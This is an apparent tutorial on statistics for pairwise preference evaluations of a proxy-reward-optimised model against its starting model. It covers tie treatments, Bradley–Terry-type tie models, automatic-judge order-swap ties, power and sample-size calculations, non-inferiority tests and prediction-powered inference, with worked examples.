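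The range of the gaps between models also matters, because moderate gaps should barely affect the tie rate. In the indecision model, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 calls 28% of pairs ties when the models are equally good, 27% when the better model has a win rate of 63%, and 22% when its win rate is 82%. The median margin in Lee's data corresponds to a win rate of 82%, so the data include many pairs far enough apart for the effect to show.

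Both findings can therefore be true, though Lee's is less certain. The main analysis covers only 34 pairs of models, six of them with small margins, and the tie rate drops more steeply than the indecision model predicts. The finding about prompts relies on an automatic judge's labels, but it has a simple explanation. A weak model and a strong one will give the same answer when asked for the capital of France, while two equally good models may write very different poems, and most readers will prefer one.

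A high tie rate is poor evidence that training changed nothing. In a test of a text-recognition reward, prompts for signs that just read OPEN may produce ties on text accuracy because both models can spell the word. Longer wording could reveal the optimised model's advantage. The choice of prompts also affects how many pairs a study needs to get enough decisive votes.

### When to force a choice

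Forced choice suits studies that collect many votes to find the direction of a subtle difference. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) left out a "no preference" option so that people could not give up on a decision too early. Its first stage collected 17,568 votes from 122 people, enough for random guesses to largely cancel out. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), people who had to choose picked uncompressed images over compressed ones 66.8% of the time, and a rating scale was significantly worse at detecting the small difference. This result supports direct comparison over rating, but it doesn't show that a tie option would have hidden the difference.

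A tie option is better when equality is a plausible and important answer, as it often is in a test of a proxy reward. If both signs are spelt correctly, raters forced to vote on text accuracy will either pick at random or vote on something else, such as the colour of the sign. A small panel has too few votes for this noise to average out reliably. Forced choice also can't show whether an evenly split panel saw no difference or had strong opinions on both sides.

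A tie option is also easier on judges. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because such a button had reduced stress and fatigue in earlier tests of image compression. *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) compared forced choice with and without such a button and concluded that including it gives better results.

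A researcher can also allow ties and later ask judges which output in each tied pair they would pick if they had to. If they choose the starting model's output in 30 of 40 tied pairs, they were probably perceiving a difference too faint to report. An even split could mean that they were guessing or that their faint preferences cancelled out. This question should come at the end of the session, because judges who learn that every tie leads to more work may stop reporting ties.

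## Analysing wins, losses and ties

A study with a tie option produces counts of wins, ties and losses. The same counts can give the optimised model a score of 85%, 71% or 51%, depending on how the researcher treats ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of votes small enough to work through by hand.

### Three judges and 150 pairs

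Weng and colleagues trained several language models on a proxy reward with three parts. An automatic judge scored each response against a checklist specific to the prompt and for overall quality, while small programs checked exact requirements such as word counts. For the human comparison, they used the weakest of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and drew 50 prompts from each of three public tests of writing and open-ended requests. The model's automatic scores rose on all three tests after training.

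Three people compared the starting model's response with the optimised model's on every prompt. They saw the two responses in random order, without knowing which model had written each. They chose the response that better satisfied the prompt, or a tie if neither was clearly better. Four automatic judges compared the same pairs.

| Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
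| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 84% | +0.41 |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 83% | +0.43 |
| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 85% | +0.37 |
| Majority of people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 85% | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 38 | 22 | 80% | +0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 40 | 22 | 80% | +0.44 |
| GLM-4.7 | 85 | 40 | 25 | 77% | +0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 93 | 35 | 22 | 81% | +0.47 |
| Majority of automatic judges | 95 | 35 | 20 | 83% | +0.50 |

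Weng and colleagues describe the human votes as a sanity check, "not intended as a statistically powered human evaluation". The team recruited the three voters internally as unpaid volunteers, and none was an expert. They couldn't see which response was which, but they may have known what result the team hoped for. They also answered only one overall question, so better writing could have hidden a loss of factual accuracy.

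The automatic judges recorded fewer ties and more losses than the people did. Every automatic judge gave the optimised model a lower win rate than any person did, but three of the four gave it a higher net preference.

### Four ways to treat a tie

**Dropping the ties** leaves 89 decisive votes, of which the optimised model won 76, or 85%. The usual test is the *sign test*, a binomial test on the decisive votes. If each decisive vote were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 76 to 13 would occur about five times in a trillion. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 77% to 91%. This analysis shows which model people choose when they have a preference, but not how often they have one.

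**Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss** gives the optimised model a win rate of (76 + 30.5)/150 = 71%. This is the share of votes it should get in a forced-choice study if undecided judges guess evenly.

**Counting ties against the optimised model** gives 76/150 = 51%, with an interval from 43% to 59%. This is the share of prompts on which training produced an improvement that most of the panel could see. It suits a developer who will replace the starting model only if users notice a benefit. When ties are counted this way, two equally good models would each score below 50%. With 40% ties, each would win about 30% of the time, so 51% is well above what equality would produce.

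**Net preference** is 76/150 − 13/150 = +0.42, or 42 percentage points. It answers how much more often training helped than hurt, over all the prompts. To find its margin of error, score each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The average score is the net preference, p_W − p_L, where p_W and p_L are the shares of wins and losses. Squaring the scores turns every decisive vote into 1 and leaves the ties at 0, so the average square is p_W + p_L. The variance of the net preference is therefore

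[p_W + p_L − (p_W − p_L)²] / n

which here is (0.593 − 0.176)/150 = 0.00278. The standard error is the square root, 0.053, and 1.96 standard errors make about 10 points. The net preference is 42 points, plus or minus 10.

The 71% is the net preference rescaled: one half plus half of 0.42. Its margin of error is therefore half that of the net preference, or about 5 points. Treating 106.5 wins out of 150 as an ordinary binomial result gives 7 points, which is too wide because counting ties as half a win makes the scores vary less than if every comparison were a win or a loss.

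The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham recommend analysing all three outcomes, using the variance above with n − 1 in place of n. They note that this is almost identical to dropping the ties when testing whether two products differ. They object to splitting ties evenly because it makes the usual test less sensitive and attributes answers to people who never gave them.

They call it "especially dangerous" to split the ties in proportion to the decisive votes. Suppose 100 votes contain 12 wins, 6 losses and 82 ties. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.24, so chance could easily produce this result. Splitting the ties two to one changes the count to 67 against 33, with a p-value of about 0.001. The p-value falls only because the researcher has counted the 82 ties as decisive votes.

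### When the choice changes the conclusion

All four treatments of the real votes agree on the direction, because wins outnumber losses by almost six to one. They would agree less in a hypothetical study with many more ties, such as one where 150 pairs produce 24 wins, 116 ties and 10 losses.

| Treatment | Real votes (76, 61, 13) | Invented votes (24, 116, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 85% | 71% |
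| Count ties as half | 71% | 55% |
| Count ties against the optimised model | 51% | 16% |
| Net preference | 42 ± 10 points | 9 ± 7 points |

A researcher who drops the ties can report a 71% win rate and a significant sign test (p = 0.02). One who splits the ties and runs a binomial test on 82 wins out of 150 finds no significant difference (p = 0.29). A third, who counts ties against the model, reports that training brought a visible benefit on only 16% of prompts.

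The binomial test on split ties is a mistake because it uses the wrong variance. The other results are all correct. People seldom had a preference, but when they did, they usually preferred the optimised model. A developer choosing between two free models might switch to the optimised one based on this evidence, but one who must pay for the training or accept slower responses probably shouldn't. The researcher has to choose the main measure before seeing the votes, because with this many ties the choice can determine the main conclusion.

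Counting ties against the optimised model is cautious only when a researcher is claiming that training helped. A researcher who wants to show that training did little damage needs the share of losses instead, which is 8.7% in the real votes, with an interval from 5% to 14%.

### Models with a tie parameter

Comparing two models takes no more than the arithmetic above. A study with several versions of a model, each meeting some of the others, needs a way to put them all on one scale. The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a positive number called its strength. If the optimised model has strength a and the starting model has strength b, the optimised model wins with probability

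a / (a + b)

The formula depends only on the ratio a/b, which equals the odds of a win. It gives no probability for a tie, so researchers must drop ties, split them or extend the model.

Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, a judge in their model picks a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, much as in the indecision model. The probabilities become

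win: a / (a + θb)

loss: b / (b + θa)

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and its natural logarithm is the threshold. When θ = 1, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry formula returns.

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that the odds of a win against a loss should equal a/b however many ties there are. Davidson also wanted ties to become more or less likely in proportion to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Together these requirements give the three outcomes probabilities in the proportions

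win : loss : tie = a : b : ν√(ab)

where ν sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that equally strong models tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). In both extensions, ties are most likely between equally strong models and become rare as the gap grows.

Fitting both to the majority votes of the three people takes a few lines. Let r be the strength ratio a/b. In the Rao–Kupper model, the odds of a win against any other outcome are r/θ, and the odds of a loss against any other outcome are 1/(θr). The observed odds are 76/74 and 13/137, so

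r² = (76/74) × (137/13) = 10.82

and r = 3.29, with θ = 3.20. In Davidson's model, the strength ratio is the ratio of wins to losses, 76/13 = 5.85, and ν = 61/√(76 × 13) = 1.94.

| Method | Strength ratio | Gap on the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties dropped | 5.85 | 307 |
| Bradley–Terry, ties counted as half | 2.45 | 156 |
| Rao–Kupper | 3.29 | 207 |
| Davidson | 5.85 | 307 |

In the last column, a tenfold strength ratio equals 400 points by convention. On this scale, the same set of votes puts the optimised model anywhere from 156 to 307 points ahead. A strength ratio cannot be interpreted unless the researcher also names the statistical model and says how ties were handled.

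The Rao–Kupper ratio is smaller because the model treats preferences below a threshold as ties. The decisive votes then come mostly from pairs with a clear difference, so they are more lopsided than people's underlying preferences. The Rao–Kupper model corrects for this, while Davidson's does not need to because it assumes that ties leave the odds between wins and losses unchanged.

These votes can't show which assumption is right. Each model has two adjustable parameters, and the data contain only two independent proportions, so both models reproduce the 76 wins, 61 ties and 13 losses exactly. Their predictions would differ if the judges had to pick a winner in the 61 tied pairs. With the strengths unchanged and the tie parameter switched off, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that the judges would choose the optimised model in about 39 of those pairs, and Davidson's model predicts 52. If the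 judges guessed at random, they would choose it in about 30.

Counting a tie as half a win works better for ranking than the table suggests. Firth and colleagues explain that estimating strengths in Davidson's model takes only each competitor's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties. If every model is compared with every other equally often, the ranking is therefore the same as in a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that half-counting violates the model's assumptions but can work well for estimating strengths. Half-counting may preserve the order of the models, but it changes the sizes of the gaps between them, as the ratios of 2.45 and 5.85 show.

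A single tie parameter can also be too simple for a large study. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both extensions to votes from Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots, the errors fell about a hundredfold. A study of two or three models has too few counts to estimate so many parameters.

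Thresholds can also separate strong preferences from weak ones. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, used an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared typewriter ribbons on a seven-step scale, with a strong preference for either ribbon at the ends and no preference in the middle. For one pair of ribbons, 26 secretaries preferred the same one, 3 had no preference and 1 preferred the other. Recording only these three counts would omit the fact that 12 of the 26 preferences were strong and only 1 was mild. Agresti's model places several thresholds along the scale, and with only three answers it becomes the Rao–Kupper model. A panel could use such a scale to distinguish slight improvements from large ones.

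### What a majority vote discards

The 76 wins are pairs on which at least two of the three judges preferred the optimised model. Majority voting counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous vote, so it hides how much the judges disagreed.

The totals published by Weng and colleagues give almost no information about how often the judges agreed. If a split of one win, one tie and one loss counts as a tie, the three human judges could have been unanimous on as few as 1 of the 150 pairs or as many as 131. The paper doesn't give the rule for such splits, or for 2–2 splits among the four automatic judges. The three people's totals are similar, but this doesn't show that they agreed, because two judges can each record 77 wins on largely different prompts.

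Majority voting also tends to exaggerate a preference. If three judges each choose the optimised model 70% of the time, independently and without ties, the majority will choose it 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. The four automatic judges show a similar effect. Their majority has a net preference of +0.50, higher than any of them reached alone. A majority result from one study is therefore not comparable with a single-judge result from another.

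A majority vote can hide damage that only one judge noticed. Suppose training introduced factual errors into 30 responses, and only one of three judges knows the subject. That judge prefers the starting model on all 30 prompts, while the other two see no difference. By majority vote, the result is 30 ties and no losses, which doesn't show the divergence.

Averaging the votes on each pair keeps more information than taking the majority. A pair with two wins and a tie scores +2/3, one with a win, a tie and a loss scores 0, and a unanimous win scores +1. The average over all 450 human votes is +0.41, close to the majority's +0.42. The researcher should calculate the margin of error from the 150 pair averages, because votes from judges who tend to agree add less information than the same number of independent votes. Treating the 450 votes as independent gives a margin of about 6 points. If the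 three people agreed as often as their totals allow, the correct margin is about 10 points. Agresti warns that when the same people judge every pair, estimates calculated as if the ratings were independent can still be sound, but their standard errors are not valid.

A statistical model can also estimate why judges disagree. *BayesJudge* (2026) separately estimates how ambiguous a pair is, how prone each judge is to confusing the possible verdicts, and how presentation order affects the verdicts. This distinguishes a pair on which good judges differ from one on which a single judge made a mistake, but a small panel provides little data for these estimates.

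### Ties that no judge chose

The ties in the human columns are deliberate answers. Many of those in the automatic columns may not be. Each automatic judge compared every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and Weng and colleagues combined the two verdicts by a rule:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| Same model twice | Win for that model |
| One model, then a tie (or the reverse) | Win for that model |
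| A different model each time | Tie |
| Tie twice | Tie |

An *order-swap tie* occurs when the judge picks a different response in each order, as in the third row. The published totals don't separate these ties from those where the judge declared a tie in both orders.

In some studies, every tie comes from inconsistent verdicts. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, used an automatic judge that had no tie option. They recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses, and left those responses out of training.

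An automatic judge may rarely answer "tie" even when it can. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five automatic judges compare 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses in both orders. Between 12% and 22% of the results were ties, depending on the judge, but over 90% of those ties came from verdicts that changed with the order. The judges' consistency figures imply that they called a tie in both orders on at most about 1% of pairs. This is partly because the sample included only pairs on which a person had picked a winner.

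Han and Kim also used a stricter rule, which counts one preference and one tie as a tie. Weng and colleagues would have counted the same verdicts as a win, so two studies with identical verdicts can report different tie rates.

Order-swap ties contain some information about quality. A judge with no random error might favour whichever response comes first, unless the other is better by more than a fixed amount. It would then contradict itself exactly when the difference in quality is smaller than that amount. Its ties would therefore mark close pairs, but the size of its position bias would determine what counts as close. A more biased judge would record more ties on the same outputs, even if it could detect every difference in quality.

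Contradictions can also come from randomness. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two automatic judges compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one for that pair. Repeating a comparison in the same order helps to separate randomness from position bias. When Han and Kim repeated the whole two-order procedure on about 500 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same combined result all three times on every pair. Its verdict had changed with the order on 14% of pairs in the main study, so its contradictions were evidently due mostly to position. GPT-6 Luna gave the same combined result all three times on only 81% of pairs, so randomness must have contributed to its ties.

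Instructions can also create ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told automatic judges to ignore citations, because the judges had favoured answers that merely looked well sourced. Stricter wording removed that bias but also led the judges to call ties on pairs with a real, moderate difference in reasoning. Two people had independently preferred the same answer in 91 of 100 such pairs. The judges still identified the correct answer at least 93% of the time when one answer was right and the other wrong, so a check on easy pairs would have missed the problem.

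The people in the study by Weng and colleagues saw each pair in only one order, so a vote swayed by position counted as a win or a loss rather than a tie. If they had voted in both orders under the same rule, their contradictory votes would also have become ties. The 61 human ties and 35 automatic ones therefore come from different procedures, and the gap between them doesn't measure how much more readily people see two responses as equal.

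When an automatic judge's preference changes with the order of the outputs, researchers should count that result separately from a tie in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either declaring such a pair a tie or sending it to a person. Sending it to a person is more useful in a test of a proxy reward, because a person can say whether the outputs are equally good or the automatic judge failed to tell them apart.

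### What to print

A report should print the number of wins, ties and losses for every axis and every comparison. Readers can then calculate any of the measures above, which they can't do from a win rate alone.

If several people judged each pair, the report should give the wins, losses and ties for each person and for the panel, and the numbers of pairs on which they were unanimous, split two to one, or all disagreed. It should also state the rule used to combine their votes. For automatic judges, it should show how many ties came from contradictory verdicts. For a study with two axes and three judges, this fits in a table of a dozen rows.

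## How many votes are needed

A study with too few votes can miss a real preference. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The figures below, like the usual power calculations, assume that votes are independent, so an unusual vote on one pair doesn't make an unusual vote on another more likely. Small panels usually violate this assumption because a few people vote repeatedly on the same few prompts, so these panels need more votes than the figures below.

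Score a decisive vote as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between two fairly similar models, such a score has a standard deviation of about one half, so the win rate from n decisive votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the optimised model is better, 90% of studies will observe a win rate above a point 1.28 standard errors below the true one. For 90% power, the true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from one half. Writing the margin as δ = 3.24/(2√n) and solving for n gives the formula that Lee recommends for planning:

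n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

| True win rate | Margin δ | Decisive votes for 90% power | Decisive votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,051 | 785 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 196 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 87 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 42 | 31 |
| 85% | 0.35 | 21 | 16 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula is an approximation, but the exact binomial power is within three percentage points of 90% at every size in the third column. The same numbers apply when people prefer the starting model, so detecting a true win rate of 40% also takes 263 decisive votes.

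Ties raise the number of comparisons needed, because the formula counts only decisive votes. If 40% of votes are ties, a researcher who needs 263 decisive votes should plan for about 440 comparisons (263/0.6).

### Thirty comparisons

In a study like that of Han and colleagues, with one vote on each of 30 prompts, one model needs 21 wins for a significant result if there are no ties (p = 0.043). A split of 20 to 10 isn't enough (p = 0.099). If ten votes are ties, one model needs to win 15 of the remaining 20 (p = 0.041).

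| True win rate | Chance of a significant win, 30 decisive votes | Chance of a significant win, 20 decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7% | 6% |
| 60% | 18% | 13% |
| 65% | 36% | 25% |
| 75% | 80% | 62% |
| 85% | 99% | 93% |

A study with 30 decisive votes can reliably detect only a large preference. If training made the model enough worse that people chose the starting model 60% of the time, about four in five such studies would fail to detect that preference.

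### Exaggerated and reversed results

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, drew attention to studies in language research that are too small to detect real differences reliably. In their hypothetical example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people would find a significant difference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people only about 30% of the time.

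In the study of 25 people, every significant win for the better system overstates the true preference of 65%, because at least 18 people (72%) must choose that system for the result to be significant. With 100 people, 61 votes are enough, so a significant result can be above or below 65%.

The exaggeration grows as power falls. With 30 decisive votes and a true win rate of 60%, the significant wins show an average win rate of 73%, so the apparent margin is 23 points above 50% instead of 10. With a true win rate of 55%, the average is 72%, so the apparent margin is more than four times the true one. About one in 15 significant results would then favor the worse model. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones.

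Researchers can't learn a study's power by putting its own result into the formula. Suppose the true win rate is 60% and a study gets 21 wins out of 30. Calculating power from the observed 70% gives 59%, but the true power is 18%. Card and colleagues advise against this calculation because it only restates the p-value.

Card and colleagues also surveyed 117 comparisons in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. All of them used rating scales. People rated 100 or fewer items in 69% of the comparisons, and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item, but 34% of the experiments didn't report how many ratings each item received. In simulations based on several large sets of ratings, a design with three people rating 100 items usually had less than 80% power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale.

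These figures don't carry over directly to pairwise votes, but other studies of human evaluation found similar problems. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), people checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in summaries from different systems. For systems close in quality, the power to detect a difference was only about 0.20 with 100 test documents and about 0.50 with 500.

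### How close real models are

Lee's study of chatbots, images and code gives some idea of the margins to expect. In the main sample of 34 chatbot pairs, the median margin was 0.321, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. But six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which would take about 506 votes to detect.

Lee reports that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so close pairs may be more common than this sample suggests. A test of a proxy reward compares two versions of the same model rather than two unrelated chatbots, so the pair may well be close, especially after light training.

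Lee also analysed votes on images, from the Pick-a-Pic collection, and on computer programs, from the website BigCodeArena. Margins of 0.10 or less occurred in 14.2% of 5,016 image comparisons and in 41% of 66 pairs of code-writing models. The median margins in these close groups were 0.045 and 0.049, which the formula converts into about 1,300 and 1,100 votes. (Lee prints higher figures, about 1,600 and 1,364, which don't follow from the formula and those medians.)

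The image and code percentages are weaker evidence than the chatbot percentage, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. If people prefer one model 70% of the time, ten votes will split 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6 about a third of the time, and the pair will look close. Chance can also make a close pair look far apart. The percentages therefore show that small observed margins occur outside chat, but they don't measure how common small true margins are.

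### Pilots, prompt selection and early stopping

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, estimating the margin and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 731 votes. But 28 wins out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 69%. At the upper end, 74 votes would be enough, but the interval also includes 50%, at which no number of votes would be enough. A pilot can show that a difference is huge, but it can't measure a small one well enough to set the size of a study. It is sounder to work out what difference would change the decision about the model and plan the study around that.

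A test can also concentrate its votes on the prompts where people's preferences are strongest. Lee proved that this can't help much when the preference is spread evenly across types of prompt. Giving each type its natural share of the votes is then within a constant factor of the best plan in the worst case. When a few types account for most of the preference, a two-stage plan can do better by collecting some votes on every type and then the rest on the types with the largest margins.

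Lee tested the two-stage plan by replaying existing votes. The plan brought no average improvement on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, average power across 15 pairs of models rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. The largest gain for any pair was 17.5 percentage points, but most pairs gained nothing. Votes collected under the plan would also no longer represent ordinary use.

A carefully written set of prompts might make differences easier to see. For pairs of models tested on both platforms, Lee found that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own questions, as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that MT-Bench produces larger margins, but the paper's figures don't clearly support this, because the median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Chatbot Arena.

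Stopping early can save votes if the researcher plans for it. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 human ratings. Most comparisons were still underpowered because the systems were similar. Statistical methods for reducing noise typically had the same effect as collecting about 20% more ratings, but many of the comparisons needed at least double the number. Checking the results at a few points fixed in advance, and stopping once the answer was clear, saved 18% of the ratings without reducing power.

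When researchers test at several points and may stop early, each test must be stricter than usual. Suppose they test after 10, 20 and 30 decisive votes, and stop as soon as one model has won at least 9 of 10, 15 of 20 or 21 of 30. Each of these results is significant at the 5% level on its own. But if the models are equally good, the chance of a false positive is 7.7%, compared with 4.3% for a single test after 30 votes.

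### Estimating power by simulation

The formula covers only the simplest design. For anything more complicated, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes true values, such as a win rate of 75% and a tie in one vote out of three. A program then simulates thousands of studies under those assumptions and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of these studies that give a significant result in the right direction.

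With 30 comparisons and those assumptions, the answer is about 55%. That is lower than the 62% for exactly 20 decisive votes because the number of ties varies from study to study, and the test is stricter for some numbers of decisive votes than for others. A simulation can also include judges with different tastes or prompts of varying difficulty. The true win and tie rates are unknown, so the researcher should repeat the simulation with several values of each.

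Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, used simulation to plan a listening study of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. In each trial, a participant heard the original recording and computer performances of two systems' sheet music, and chose the closer match. Ties were not allowed. Each participant completed 30 trials. For each possible number of participants, the researchers simulated 300 studies:

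| Participants | Votes | Share of simulated studies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

The researchers wanted at least 90% statistical power and aimed for 100 participants to allow for dropouts and careless answers. They collected 3,180 votes from 106 people, who were paid a total of $1,060, or about 33 cents per vote. At that rate, the 1,051 votes needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about $350, so a larger study of quick tasks may cost less than expected.

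"Success" here meant recovering a stable ranking, with a stable top five and similar results from different ways of combining the votes, rather than finding a significant difference between two systems. The 3,180 votes were spread over 276 possible pairs of systems, so each pair received only about 12, and one system would have to win at least 10 of them for a significant difference. The ranking can still be reliable, because each system took part in about 265 comparisons, but the 95% doesn't apply to any particular pair. A study comparing one starting model with one optimised model needs a simulation of that comparison.

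### Testing for the absence of harm

Suppose a developer has trained an image model on a text-recognition reward and wants to know whether its pictures got worse. In 30 decisive votes on visual quality, the optimised model wins 13 and loses 17. The p-value is 0.58, so the developer reports no significant loss of quality. But the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 27% to 61%, so the votes are also compatible with a severe loss of quality.

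With 30 votes, a test will show no significant difference 96% of the time if the two models are equally good, and 82% of the time if optimisation has made the model worse and people choose it only 40% of the time. Finding no significant loss is therefore very weak evidence that the reward is sound.

A *non-inferiority test* can provide evidence that any harm is small. Before collecting votes, the developer decides how large a loss would be acceptable. With a tolerance of m = 0.10, for instance, the optimised model passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is above 40%. A small study will usually fail this test, so the developer can't pass simply by collecting too few votes.

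The sample size follows from the same reasoning as before. If the models are equally good, the true win rate of 50% must be 3.24 standard errors above the limit for a 90% chance of passing, so

n ≈ 2.63/m²

With a tolerance of 0.10, the test needs 263 decisive votes, and the optimised model must win at least 122 of them (46%). Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 raises the number of votes needed to 1,051. With only 30 votes, the optimised model would have to win at least 18 to rule out a win rate of 40%, and a model exactly as good as the starting model would win that many only 18% of the time.

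The tolerance is a value judgement. With a tolerance of 0.10, a model could pass even if people chose the starting model 58% of the time, which some developers would consider a clear loss. Like the choice of primary comparison, the tolerance has to be recorded before the votes come in.

Passing this test on visual quality doesn't show that the reward measures anything useful. That takes a significant win on text accuracy.

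An *equivalence test* rules out a large difference in either direction by requiring the whole confidence interval to be within the tolerance, for example between 40% and 60%. Two equally good models can now fail on either side, so keeping the total risk of failure at 10% means allowing only 5% on each side. This replaces 1.28 with 1.645 in the calculation and raises the sample size to about 3.25/m², or 325 votes for a tolerance of 0.10. If the proxy reward rose substantially, passing an overall equivalence test is evidence that the reward has diverged from human preference.

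When ties are common, it may make more sense to set the tolerance in terms of net preference, which keeps ties in the total. If D is the share of votes that are decisive and M is the largest acceptable loss in net preference, the total number of votes for a non-inferiority test is about

n ≈ 10.5 × D/M²

If only 20% of votes are decisive and the developer accepts a net preference as low as −0.10, the study needs about 210 votes, of which about 42 will be decisive. Applying the 0.10 tolerance to the win rate instead would require 263 decisive votes, or more than 1,300 in total. The first study is smaller because it allows a lower win rate among people who notice a difference. With 20% decisive votes, a net preference of −0.10 means 5% wins and 15% losses, a win rate of only 25%. That may be acceptable if most users see no change, but not if the decisive votes come from the customers who care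 most about the pictures.

### Adding automatic votes

Automatic judges can vote on thousands of pairs at little cost, but their votes may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human votes to correct a large number of automatic ones. People judge a random sample of the pairs, and an automatic judge votes on all of them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimated win rate as

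h + λ × (a_rest − a_sample)

where h is the win rate in the human votes, a_sample is the automatic judge's win rate on the same pairs, and a_rest is its win rate on the pairs that no person judged. The number λ sets how much the automatic votes count. If the judge favours the optimised model everywhere, both a_rest and a_sample rise by about the same amount, and the bias cancels. What remains is information about whether the sample happened to be easier or harder for the optimised model than the other pairs.

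Take 1,000 pairs, of which people judge 100, with no ties:

| | Automatic judge picks optimised model | Automatic judge picks starting model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks optimised model | 44 | 11 | 55 |
| Person picks starting model | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The automatic judge agrees with people on 68 pairs. On the other 900 pairs, it picks the optimised model 60% of the time. The best λ is the covariance of the human and automatic votes divided by the variance of the automatic votes, multiplied by the share of pairs without a human vote:

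λ = 0.9 × (0.44 − 0.55 × 0.65) / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.33

The estimate is 0.55 + 0.33 × (0.60 − 0.65), or about 53.4%. This is lower than the 55% from the human votes alone because the automatic judge chose the optimised model more often in the sample than elsewhere. The margin of error shrinks only from 9.8 to 9.2 percentage points, as if people had judged 112 pairs instead of 100.

The original version of the method always sets λ to 1. Here it would give an estimate of 50% with a margin of error of 11.4 points, which is worse than ignoring the automatic judge. Choosing λ from the data is therefore essential when the judge is weak.

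How many human votes the method saves depends on the correlation ρ between human and automatic votes. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, show that the share saved is ρ², provided that the automatic votes are plentiful. If both people and the automatic judge pick each model about half the time, ρ is twice their rate of agreement minus one:

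| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human votes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% |

Agreement on real votes is often near the lower end. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences in a collection of Chatbot Arena votes. Zhou and colleagues measured average savings in human votes of 5.7% to 12.2% with four automatic judges they had not adapted to the task. Training one of these judges further on human votes about other models raised its saving on Chatbot Arena from 8.3% to 24.8%. At a saving of 12%, a study that needs 263 decisive votes could manage with about 231, and a study with 30 would be as informative as one with about 34.

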